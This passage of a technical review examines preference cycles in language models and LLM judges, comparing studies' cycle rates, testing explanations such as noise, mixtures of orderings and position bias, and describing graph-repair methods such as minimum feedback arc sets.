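The base models may have passed because they always picked the first gamble or answered at random, rather than because they have transitive preferences. When both orders are pooled, either behaviour produces even splits, which violate neither condition. In a Bayes factor analysis, such splits leave weak stochastic transitivity undecided but strongly support the mixture of rankings, since an even split on every pair is well within the range the mixture allows. The base models' results consistently favoured the mixture, as this explanation would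 predict. Only Llama 3 70B Instruct's results favoured weak stochastic transitivity, which would fit a model with firmer preferences. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how often each model changed its answer when the gambles switched places.

Blumer and colleagues used options that give even less reason to prefer one over another. For every ordered pair of baby names, they picked the winner by a vote across their 50 wordings of the question, then looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest of these results. That ranking contradicted about 7% of the results for baby names, compared with 9% for fictional cities and 17% for numbers. The wording of the question affected the answers more for numbers than for names or cities, which may be why the results for numbers were the least consistent.

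Single wordings did worse than the vote. For names, nearly all of them left between 10% and 28% of the arrows pointing backwards. The exception was a wording that made the model choose in alphabetical order almost every time. One of the two worst wordings was "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", even though it seems neutral. All wordings were more consistent than random arrows.

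A model that had a single ranking of the names and followed it in 72% of its answers would produce about the same numbers, so they don't show that 28% of the tested model's choices belong to cycles. Position bias also adds to the 28%, because each presentation order has its own arrow. The consistency analysis doesn't name its model, but this bias was large in the main experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. It must therefore have picked the first name under both orders in at least 64% of comparisons, which would leave at least 32% of its arrows pointing backwards even without any cycles of three names.

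### Verdicts about text

LLM judges compare texts that differ in quality, so there is more reason to expect a stable ranking. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, by having GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers of three chatbots at a time. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic for 4.0% of the instructions when the chatbots were far apart in strength (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B) and for 8.4% when they were close (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4).

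GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 21% to 23% of the instructions, regardless of which chatbots it compared, which is not far below the rate for coin flips. Most of the chatbots were better at following instructions than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell their answers apart and that its verdicts reflected its biases instead.

The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. None of the 1,140 possible sets of three from the 20 chatbots was cyclic. A few cycles appeared when the researchers instead showed each pair only once, in a random order.

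A ranking can still depend on the baseline even without a cycle, because it uses the size of each chatbot's win rate and not just which chatbot won. In the results Xu and colleagues report, GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline is Llama-3-70B (win rates of 68% and 67%) but below it when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus (68% and 72%). Head to head, the two tied at 50%. This reversal alone is weak evidence of an inconsistent judge, because a lead of one percentage point over 805 instructions could easily be chance, and because GPT-4-Turbo was judging its own answers.

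Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament as a remedy. The judge compares every chatbot with every other, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one score per chatbot. The researchers checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% with a fixed baseline to 86.3% with the tournament. For 20 chatbots, which form 190 pairs, this means the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13.

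This is a modest gain for ten times as many match-ups, 190 instead of 19. To add a new chatbot with fewer match-ups, the researchers also designed a tournament that works like a binary search, pairing the newcomer with opponents near its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, this would take five match-ups instead of 19, and they report nearly identical results. Both tournaments make the ranking depend less on any single opponent, but neither makes the judge more consistent.

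In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between detailed answers to "how" and "why" questions, and tested three LLM judges on a sample of these longer texts. To reduce randomness, they asked each question three times at temperature 0 and used the majority answer. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

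The paper doesn't report how many sets of answers were tested for transitivity or the order of the answers within each pair. Its example of a cycle lists the comparisons as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If the judges saw the answers in that order, position bias may account for some of the violations. In a separate test, swapping the answers changed GPT-4o's agreement with people by half a percentage point and the other two judges' agreement by nearly two points. This result is consistent with position bias as an explanation.

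*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller test in an appendix. Two Llama 3 models compared chatbot responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the researchers varied the order of the responses. The models' preferences violated transitivity in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 7.6% for the 70B version. Asking only which response followed the instructions better, instead of which was better overall, reduced the rates to 8.5% and 6.0%.

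Irrelevant alternatives also affected the same judges' rankings. The judges ranked three responses at once, then ranked them again after the researchers replaced one. The order of the two unchanged responses reversed in 7% to 17% of samples, depending on the model and the replaced response's position in the list. For these judges, ranking three responses at once was no more reliable than comparing pairs.

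### Scoring each text separately

A judge can also score each text without seeing the others. Preferences derived from these scores are always transitive, but the verdicts may not be better.

The main experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that current language models have intransitive preferences in one respect. The researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, without changing its content. Four Llama and Qwen judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

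Judges produce many more ties when they score answers than when they compare them directly. In another experiment, both answers were designed to follow their formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the correct result. The judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. On other tasks, a seven-point scale could hide small but real differences, which is where pairwise judges produce most of their cycles.

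Jahan and colleagues compared LLM judges with a logistic regression trained to predict people's choices from the differences between two answers on nine qualities, such as coherence, completeness and grammar. The regression agreed with people 68% of the time, and the LLM judges 68% to 69%. A model of this kind in effect gives each answer one weighted score, so its choices can't be cyclic, apart from the effect of any fixed bias towards one position. Some of its inputs, including the ratings for coherence and completeness, do come from language models, but on this dataset the judges gained almost no accuracy from being able to compare two answers directly.

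### Why the figures differ

The table lists the main results. "Choice" means that the models chose between options for themselves, and "verdict" means that they judged text.

| Study | Models | Options | Treatment of order | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Largest of 23 models | Choice: 500 outcomes | Both, pooled | Cyclic sets of three | Below 1% |
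| Song and colleagues | Ten Llama models | Choice: sets of five gambles | Both, pooled | Tests with substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity | 1 of 300 |
| Blumer and colleagues | Not named | Choice: baby names | Both, separate arrows | Backward arrows | 7% by vote, up to 28% for one wording |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verdict: three chatbots' answers | Both, averaged | Instructions with a cycle | 4.0% to 8.4% |
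| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Verdict: three chatbots' answers | Both, averaged | Instructions with a cycle | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verdict: 20 chatbots, averaged over instructions | Both, averaged | Cyclic sets of three | None |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict: long answers | Not reported | Violations, probably among testable sets | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
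| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct | Verdict: chatbot responses | Varied | Samples with a violation | 10.8%, 7.6% |

Much of the spread in cycle rates comes from how close the options are. A rate below 1% is easier to reach when the options differ widely in importance, as in a list that includes both pet parrots and dying children. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes but chooses at random between any two that are within 42 places of each other. About 16% of its choices would then be random. A set of three outcomes can only produce a cycle if the middle-ranked one is within 42 places of both others. About 4% of sets meet this condition, and a quarter of those would be cyclic, so the cycle rate would be just under 1%. If a researcher instead picked all three outcomes from the same stretch of 42 places, the same model would have a cycle rate of 25%.

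So the low rate for large models and the 8.4% for GPT-4-Turbo on similar chatbots don't show that models are more consistent about outcomes than about text. Testing that would require outcome and text options that are equally close, for example sets in which the model's choice probabilities are equally near one half.

Aggregating judgments before counting cycles also lowers the figures. Blumer and colleagues combined 50 wordings by vote, and Xu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of instructions. Both steps cancel errors that point in different directions. The right level of aggregation depends on the use. Ranking chatbots requires consistent average preferences, and GPT-4-Turbo's averages had no cycles. But someone who uses the judge to pick the best answer to each prompt, perhaps as training data for another model, will still encounter the cycles on individual instructions.

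Denominators differ as well, and this may matter most for the figures from Jahan and colleagues. They call a set testable only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, they regard the third comparison as irrelevant. Every cycle is testable by this rule, but if the labels are arbitrary, a consistent ranking is testable only when B happens to be in the middle, which is true one time in three. If the cycle rate among all sets is c, the rate among testable sets is therefore

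c/(c + (1 − c)/3) = 3c/(1 + 2c).

Coin flips would give 50% by this count, not 25%. If the published figures refer to testable sets, as the paper's explanation suggests, the corresponding cycle rates would be about 1.6% for GPT-4o, 4.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 5.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges' ranking would stay the same, but Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fall within GPT-4-Turbo's range on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o would fall below it.

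Tripathi and colleagues report results that are similarly open to interpretation. They record a violation when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. If the judge could declare ties, as in their other pairwise experiments, this definition also includes sets where A and C tie, which aren't cycles. They also don't define a "sample". If it's a prompt with four responses, it contains four sets of three, and one cycle among them would be enough for the whole sample to count as a violation.

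Two of the figures can't be compared directly with cycle rates. The share of backward arrows for names can approach 50% for random answers, and it includes contradictions about a single pair. The 1 in 300 figure for the gambles counts statistical tests, which can miss a violation because 20 answers per pair are too few. Comparing models within one study is safer because the options and the method stay the same.

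Larger or stronger models are mostly more consistent in comparisons of this kind. The cycle rate fell with scale in Mazeika and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Llama 3 8B. The pattern is less clear among the three judges of long answers. They agreed with people about equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than three times as many violations as GPT-4o, so being good at picking the better answer evidently doesn't guarantee consistency.

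Larger models may have fewer intransitive cycles partly because they are more decisive. When a model picks the same option nearly every time, its answers vary less at random, so fewer cycles arise from noise. Larger models may also have more coherent preferences, and the falling cycle rate fits both explanations.

### Newer models and reasoning

The trend with scale is based on models released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The evidence from models judging long answers extends to Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Blumer and colleagues included a 2026 model, Qwen 3.5 35B, in their main experiment, but they measured which features it favours, such as names that start with a vowel. We can't tell from those win rates whether its choices form cycles.

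Some of the 2026 studies are encouraging but narrow. Jev's cycle rate of 0.8% comes from a classifier that writes no text, and the almost perfectly transitive choices in Buchanan and Foster's study were between portfolios described by two numbers. Wasson and colleagues tested newer chat models such as GPT-5.2 on moral violations, but with reasoning turned off. However, GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason before it answers, produced the cycle about the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

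The trend may not hold for reasoning models. Liu and colleagues found that asking for reasoning usually made verdicts less transitive, but they prompted ordinary chat models to reason, and models trained to reason may behave differently. Testing one model on the same 500 outcomes with reasoning on and off, with enough repeats to tell stable cycles from noise, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

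## Are the cycles noise, several orderings, or the lack of an ordering?

There are four main explanations for the preference cycles that language models produce. A model may follow one ranking but make random errors. It may have several consistent rankings and answer each time from one chosen at random (a mixture of orderings). It may compare different pairs of options on different attributes. Or it may have no stable ordering, so that its choices depend on details of the prompt. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly on gambles, moral cases and factual questions, so the results may not apply to LLM judges. Some researchers also attribute cycles in LLM judges to ambiguous pairs in the training data.

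### What each explanation predicts

If every option has one fixed score and each answer adds independent noise, choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. As shown earlier, any cycles then come from small samples and disappear with more answers, unless options are exactly tied.

A mixture of orderings can produce cycles that never disappear. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a doctoral adviser who always meets her student at the nearer of two places. She teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, next to the library (B) on Wednesdays, and across the street from the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her totals form a cycle, although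 she follows a consistent ranking every day. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, where majorities can be cyclic even if every voter has a consistent ranking.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. In any strict ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. Whatever the mixture of rankings, therefore,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

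The adviser's three probabilities of 2/3 add up to exactly this limit of 2. If a model went round the same cycle with a probability of 0.9 for each pair, the sum would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. The sum is 3 in a cyclic state and at most 2 under a ranking, so the model would have to be in a cyclic state at least 70% of the time.

Choices can break the limit without forming a cycle. In another example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a second adviser picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. In a mixture of orderings, if A beats B on 90% of days and B beats C on 90% of days, both must hold on at least 80% of days, so A would have to beat C on at least 80% of days, not 70%.

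A sum of at most 2 is weak evidence that a model has several rankings. A model with no preferences that answers by coin flip has a sum of 1.5. A single ranking with independent noise also stays within the limit, because it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stricter condition. A sum clearly above 2 rules out both several rankings and a single noisy ranking.

Switching between attributes can push the sum above the limit. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. If two applicants are within three IQ points of each other, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence.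 The rule involves no randomness, so each of these choices has probability 1 and the sum is 3. The rule also predicts the direction of the cycle, which noise around a tie does not.

The last explanation, that the model has no stable ordering, predicts that rankings will change when someone rewords the question or swaps the options. It is hard to test directly because it rules out few possible results, and most of its support comes from the other explanations failing to account for the cycles.

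### Seven models and up to five orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models chose which of two people to sacrifice, which joke was funnier, which US city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. In each task, the models compared every pair of 50 items.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulations described earlier allow, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis of a single ordering with independent noise. They also rejected it when they analyzed each combination of wording and presentation order separately, so the violations didn't arise only from pooling different prompts.

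The size of the violations varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the average shortfall within one wording and order was typically 9 percentage points larger than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 percentage points larger. That difference is statistically significant, but for practical purposes the model has one ordering of cities.

To explain the violations, the researchers proposed a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

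P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))].

For each answer, the model draws one of up to five components, where component k has probability π_k. With probability α_k, it then chooses by a fair coin flip, which allows for language models whose responses describe the choice as random. Otherwise, it follows a Bradley–Terry model in which option i has the score θ_ik. The choice probabilities stay within the limit of 2 no matter how many components there are.

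The fit gives each component a weight, and Chawla and colleagues summarize the weights as an effective number of components. This number is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two components have half each. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6. An asterisk in the table marks fits that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
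| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The researchers compare a language model to a parliament because it might have absorbed several orderings, first from the texts of millions of authors with incompatible values and then from annotators who may have judged by different standards. To see what such orderings look like in people, they fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, did roughly the opposite, favoring doctors and executives. Gemma 4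 31B had only one component, which resembled the largest human one (a correlation of 0.68). The components of Gemma 3 12B resembled neither of these human components.

The factual tasks are harder to explain as a parliament of value systems, because cities have only one correct order by population. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 41st of the 50 cities in its main component and third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". A component can therefore reflect a mistake about a few items instead of a system of values, and researchers can't tell which from the fit alone.

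They then checked whether the additional components improve predictions. They left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choice probabilities. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On jokes and city populations, it gained little or nothing. The researchers attribute this to fits with close to one component, but the table shows effective numbers well above 1 for most models on both tasks. In those cases, the fit included several orderings that hardly improved the predictions.

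Conversely, the effective number was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ordering for all of them. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had some of the largest violations in the study. A mixture with one component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't explain the violations in any of the eight.

The individual counts may also be unreliable. Four of the 28 fits did not converge. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true parameters less reliably with five components than with fewer, which makes DeepSeek-R1 14B's count of 4.89 on the moral dilemmas less certain. The fit also can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related comparisons together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the choices are their only evidence that the components exist, and suggest looking for the components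 in the models' written reasoning or activations.

### Five models and 60 choice sets

Wasson and colleagues came to a different conclusion about mixtures. They asked Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles. For example, one pair was a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). They used six groups of such acts, ranging from most to least severe, and two presentation orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. Each set contained 21 choice probabilities, one for each pair of principles.

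In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the more likely choice in every pair. In only eight did the model follow the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 throughout, and six of those sets came from GPT-5.2. To test for a mixture, the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles and searched for weights that would reproduce the 21 probabilities. They found such weights for 13 sets. (With more than five options, staying within the limit of 2 for every three is necessary but no longer sufficient.)

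All 13 of these sets also agreed with a single ranking. The other 24 sets contained cycles, and none of them fit a mixture of orderings, so a mixture does not explain any of the cycles for these models and prompts.

However, the mixture test is very strict. Llama 4 followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only one set, and that set failed the test. This can happen if a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 but A over C with probability 0.9, since a mixture requires at least 0.98. Even a tiny shortfall counts as a failure, and the paper leaves the numerical tolerance blank. Reporting how far each set is from the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass or fail.

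Presentation order mattered more than such small shortfalls. Reversing every pair changed the ranking or its cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In Grok's fourth group, both orders gave a consistent ranking, but the two rankings were almost opposites, with violations of physical care falling from worst to second-least bad. A model that gave the same number for each pair in both orders would reverse its ranking exactly, so Grok must mostly have responded to position in this group. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same ranking or the same cycles under both orders in three of its six groups.

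### What averaging does to the evidence

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. For every model except Llama 4, the averages fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The four models' single rankings were similar, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages fit a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets of probabilities did.

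For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in individual groups. Wasson and colleagues write that this was also true of GPT-5.2, but in their appendix, GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth group, in both presentation orders. The agreement between models may also come from the examples instead of the principles, because human raters considered the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty in every group.

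If several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because the mixtures' weights can also be averaged. Sets that don't fit can still average into one that does, as Gemini's did. But averaging can either create or remove a single ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for A over B, B over C and A over C, which gives the ranking ABC. Another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

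### Can both studies be right?

When Chawla and colleagues reject "random utility models", they mean models with one score per option and independent noise. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for any mixture of rankings, including the kind that Chawla and colleagues support. Apart from this difference in terminology, the two groups disagree about whether mixtures describe the choices.

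Part of the disagreement comes from the standard each study applies. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one Bradley–Terry ranking, and Wasson and colleagues asked whether it reproduces them exactly. A mixture can pass the first test and fail the second. The studies also have no models in common. One sampled final answers, in some cases after reasoning, while the other read the probability of the first token with reasoning turned off.

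Pooling answers may matter even more. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from four wordings and both presentation orders together, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Position bias could make the same model look very different in the two analyses.

Suppose a model gives A a score of 0, B 0.6 and C 1.2, adds one point to whichever option comes first, and picks the higher total. If each pair is shown in alphabetical order, the model picks A over B (1 to 0.6), B over C (1.6 to 1.2), and C over A (1.2 to 1). This is a perfect cycle. The probabilities of these three choices sum to 3, so no mixture of orderings fits. If every pair is reversed, the model picks B over A, C over B, and C over A, which gives the ranking CBA.

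On average across both presentation orders, the model picks A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and C over A every time. These probabilities now sum to exactly 2, and an equal mixture of the rankings CAB and BCA fits them perfectly, although the model follows neither. A single Bradley–Terry model would fit badly, because even splits between A and B and between B and C would imply an even split between A and C. The model actually has one scale and a position bias, but a researcher who kept the presentation orders separate would find a cycle that no mixture of rankings can explain, and one who pooled them might find two orderings.

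This example also applies to the check that Chawla and colleagues made within each wording and order, because keeping the order fixed is what creates the cycle. Their main analysis pools both orders, which avoids the problem at least if the bias is the same for every pair, but it also pools the wordings. To exclude both sources at once, they would have to average the two orders within each wording and then check whether any sums still exceed 2 by more than sampling error.

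Position bias is unlikely to explain all the cycles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) extended their earlier work on gambles to 20 models and averaged the two presentation orders. Most models fit a mixture in nearly all of their 30 choice sets, but Gemma 3 27B did so in only five or six. A bias of equal size for every pair couldn't cause this, because averaging would bring the sum back to 2 or below.

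The other models' good results don't necessarily mean that they have several orderings. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of sets that fit a mixture from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. A higher temperature moves every choice probability towards 1/2, and choices with probabilities of exactly 1/2 always fit a mixture. Base models also fit mixtures more often than models trained to follow instructions but agreed with a single ranking less often, which suggests that many of the base models' choices were close to even.

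One ranking with independent noise is too simple for most of these models, but the evidence for several orderings is weaker than the component counts suggest. The mixture's better predictions could come from real orderings, differences between wordings, or position bias that the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent. The cycles found by Wasson and colleagues are clearer evidence against a mixture than for the lack of an ordering, because a single ranking with a strong position bias would also produce them.

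### Do models switch between attributes?

Tversky tried to produce cycles in people with the gambles described earlier. He showed the odds as sectors of a disc instead of numbers, so that small differences were easy to ignore. In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates seemed to switch which attribute they based their choices on. He then tested these eight over five weeks, asking them about each pair 20 times.

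Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five of the eight students. One student picked the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between adjacent gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the first and last gambles. Another explained that he went by the prize when the odds were close and by the odds when they were far apart. He didn't think this would make his choices intransitive, but said he wasn't sure.

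Psychologists have disputed Tversky's result ever since. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) attributes the controversy to his statistical analysis, which didn't allow participants to have different true orders. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed his data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that people exceeded the limit of 2 about as rarely as chance would predict. A mixture of consistent rankings could therefore explain the choices. In later experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any rule of the kind Tversky proposed.

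Song and colleagues looked for the pattern in language models, using Tversky's gambles and two newer sets. Of the 6,000 sets of three gambles across all models and question formats, 330 formed cycles. In 222 of these, the model picked the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart, as Tversky's rule predicts. The other 108 ran in the opposite direction. If the cycles came only from noise around ties, the two directions should be about equally common.

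Attribute switching plausibly explains this imbalance, but not all the cycles. A third of them ran opposite to the rule's prediction, and five of the 20 models produced more cycles in that direction than in the predicted one. Qwen 3 30B alone produced 54 of the 222 cycles that matched the rule. Most models also stayed within the limits of a mixture, so they can't have applied the rule as firmly as Tversky's employer did. The test works only because gambles have two obvious attributes and a known order. With moral dilemmas or essays, researchers would first have to identify which attributes the model uses.

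The same study contains some evidence that models don't have stable orderings. A single ranking fit 78% of sets when the odds were written as percentages and 70% when they were written as fractions. In the researchers' earlier study of ten Llama models, most violations came from percentages. Different models and methods may explain the reversal, but neither format reliably produces more consistent choices.

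The researchers also showed 12 of the models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. If a model drew an ordering at random and then followed it, this record should have helped it stay consistent. But the average number of sets that agreed with a single ordering fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fit a mixture of orderings fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The results also varied widely with the order of the questions. These findings count against the idea that a model adopts one set of values and keeps it for a conversation, though they don't refute a mixture that draws a new ordering for every answer. The record may also have confused some of the models, which were mostly small and included several base models.

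### When repair makes sense

If cycles are noise around one ranking, a repair that removes them recovers a ranking the model already has. Asking the model about each pair more times would give the same result, so repair reduces the number of samples needed.

If a model has several orderings, repairing a cycle means choosing one of them. Suppose that, like the adviser, a model answers equally often from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Its majority choices form a cycle, and reversing any one of the three arrows produces one of these rankings. All three fit the data equally well, and each contradicts two thirds of the model's answers on one pair. A developer who wants an average quality ranking might accept this. For moral questions, Chawla and colleagues warn that a single ordering can hide coherent views that different users would endorse, and they suggest treating the choice between those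 views as a question of governance.

Resolving a cycle caused by attribute switching requires a decision about trade-offs. The employer had a reason for each of the three choices, and the preference graph doesn't show which one to reverse. That depends on how many years of experience are worth one IQ point. Once the employer decides this and applies it to every applicant, the cycle disappears, and no algorithm has to change the graph.

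If there is no stable ordering, a repair algorithm will still return a ranking, but the prompts will determine much of it. Grok's nearly opposite rankings contained no cycles, so the algorithm would have left both unchanged. A developer can detect this problem by computing the ranking from some wordings and presentation orders and checking whether it predicts the model's choices under others. If it doesn't, removing the cycles won't make the ranking more reliable.

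## How does graph repair turn cyclic choices into a consistent order?

Graph repair changes, removes or reweights the arrows of a preference graph until the options can be ranked. Each method gives up something different, so the same choices can lead to different rankings. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.8, and C over A with 0.6. These probabilities add up to 2.3, but any mixture of consistent rankings would give a total of at most 2, so no such mixture could explain the cycle.

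### Removing the cheapest arrows

The most direct repair removes arrows until no cycle is left. Each arrow has a weight for the strength of the preference, such as the choice probability minus 0.5. The algorithm looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle (the minimum feedback arc set). In the example, the weights are 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, so the algorithm removes C over A, which has the smallest weight. The remaining arrows give the ranking A, B, C.

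To interpret these weights, suppose the model answers each question 100 times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 90 of the 300 answers: 10 for B over A, 20 for C over B, and 60 for C over A. The next-best ranking, C, A, B, contradicts 130. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proves that finding the minimum-weight feedback arc set is equivalent in general to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, known as the Kemeny ranking. The equivalence holds if the weights also reflect how many answers each pair has.

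Weighting arrows by log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes the algorithm less likely to remove near-certain preferences. Suppose it can break two cycles by removing either one arrow with p = 0.99 or two arrows with p = 0.75 each. With the first kind of weight, p − 0.5, the single arrow weighs slightly less than the pair (0.49 against 0.50), so the algorithm removes the single arrow. With log-odds, the single arrow weighs about twice as much as the pair (4.6 against 2.2), so the algorithm removes the pair instead.

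Either way, the repair discards the removed preference. The model chose C over A 60% of the time, but the final ranking puts A above C and doesn't record the disagreement. It also doesn't record whether the model chose A over B 90% of the time or 51%.

Finding the lowest-weight set of edges to change is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large graph. For a small graph, a computer can check every possible ranking, and eight options have only 40,320. Another method stores the best order for each subset of options, which means storing about a million orders for 20 options and about 10^15 for 50.

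For larger graphs, Blumer and colleagues and others use a greedy algorithm that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds the ranking from both ends:

1. Move any option that loses to none of the remaining options to the front.
2. Move any option that beats none of the remaining options to the back.
3. If there is no such option, take the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses and put it next at the front.
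4. Repeat until every option has a place, then remove the arrows that point backwards.

In a weighted version, A has a surplus of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, B of −0.1 and C of −0.2. A therefore goes first, and B follows because nothing left beats it. Without weights, every option has one win and one loss, so the algorithm must pick the first one arbitrarily. If it starts with B, it returns B, C, A and discards the model's strongest preference. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the unweighted version to turn an LLM judge's verdicts into training rewards, typically for groups of at most eight responses. At that size, checking every ranking would guarantee the smallest possible set of discarded verdicts, although it wouldn't resolve ties like the one between A, B and C.

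*Close and Sort* (2026) replaces the table of log-odds with a simpler approximation, for which its algorithm can find the best ranking exactly. The paper tests this on 3,600 sets of verdicts by LLM judges, of which 35% contained a cycle of three. On those cyclic sets, the algorithm's rankings fell short of the true optimum by 0.055 on a normalized scale. Borda scores, which rank options by their average result against all others, fell short by 0.099.

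### Tying the options on a cycle

A repair can declare a tie between all options that lie on a common cycle instead of removing arrows. Two options belong to the same group, called a strongly connected component, if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. The groups never form a cycle. If every pair of options has an arrow, the groups form a ranking in which each option ties with the others in its group and beats every option in lower groups.

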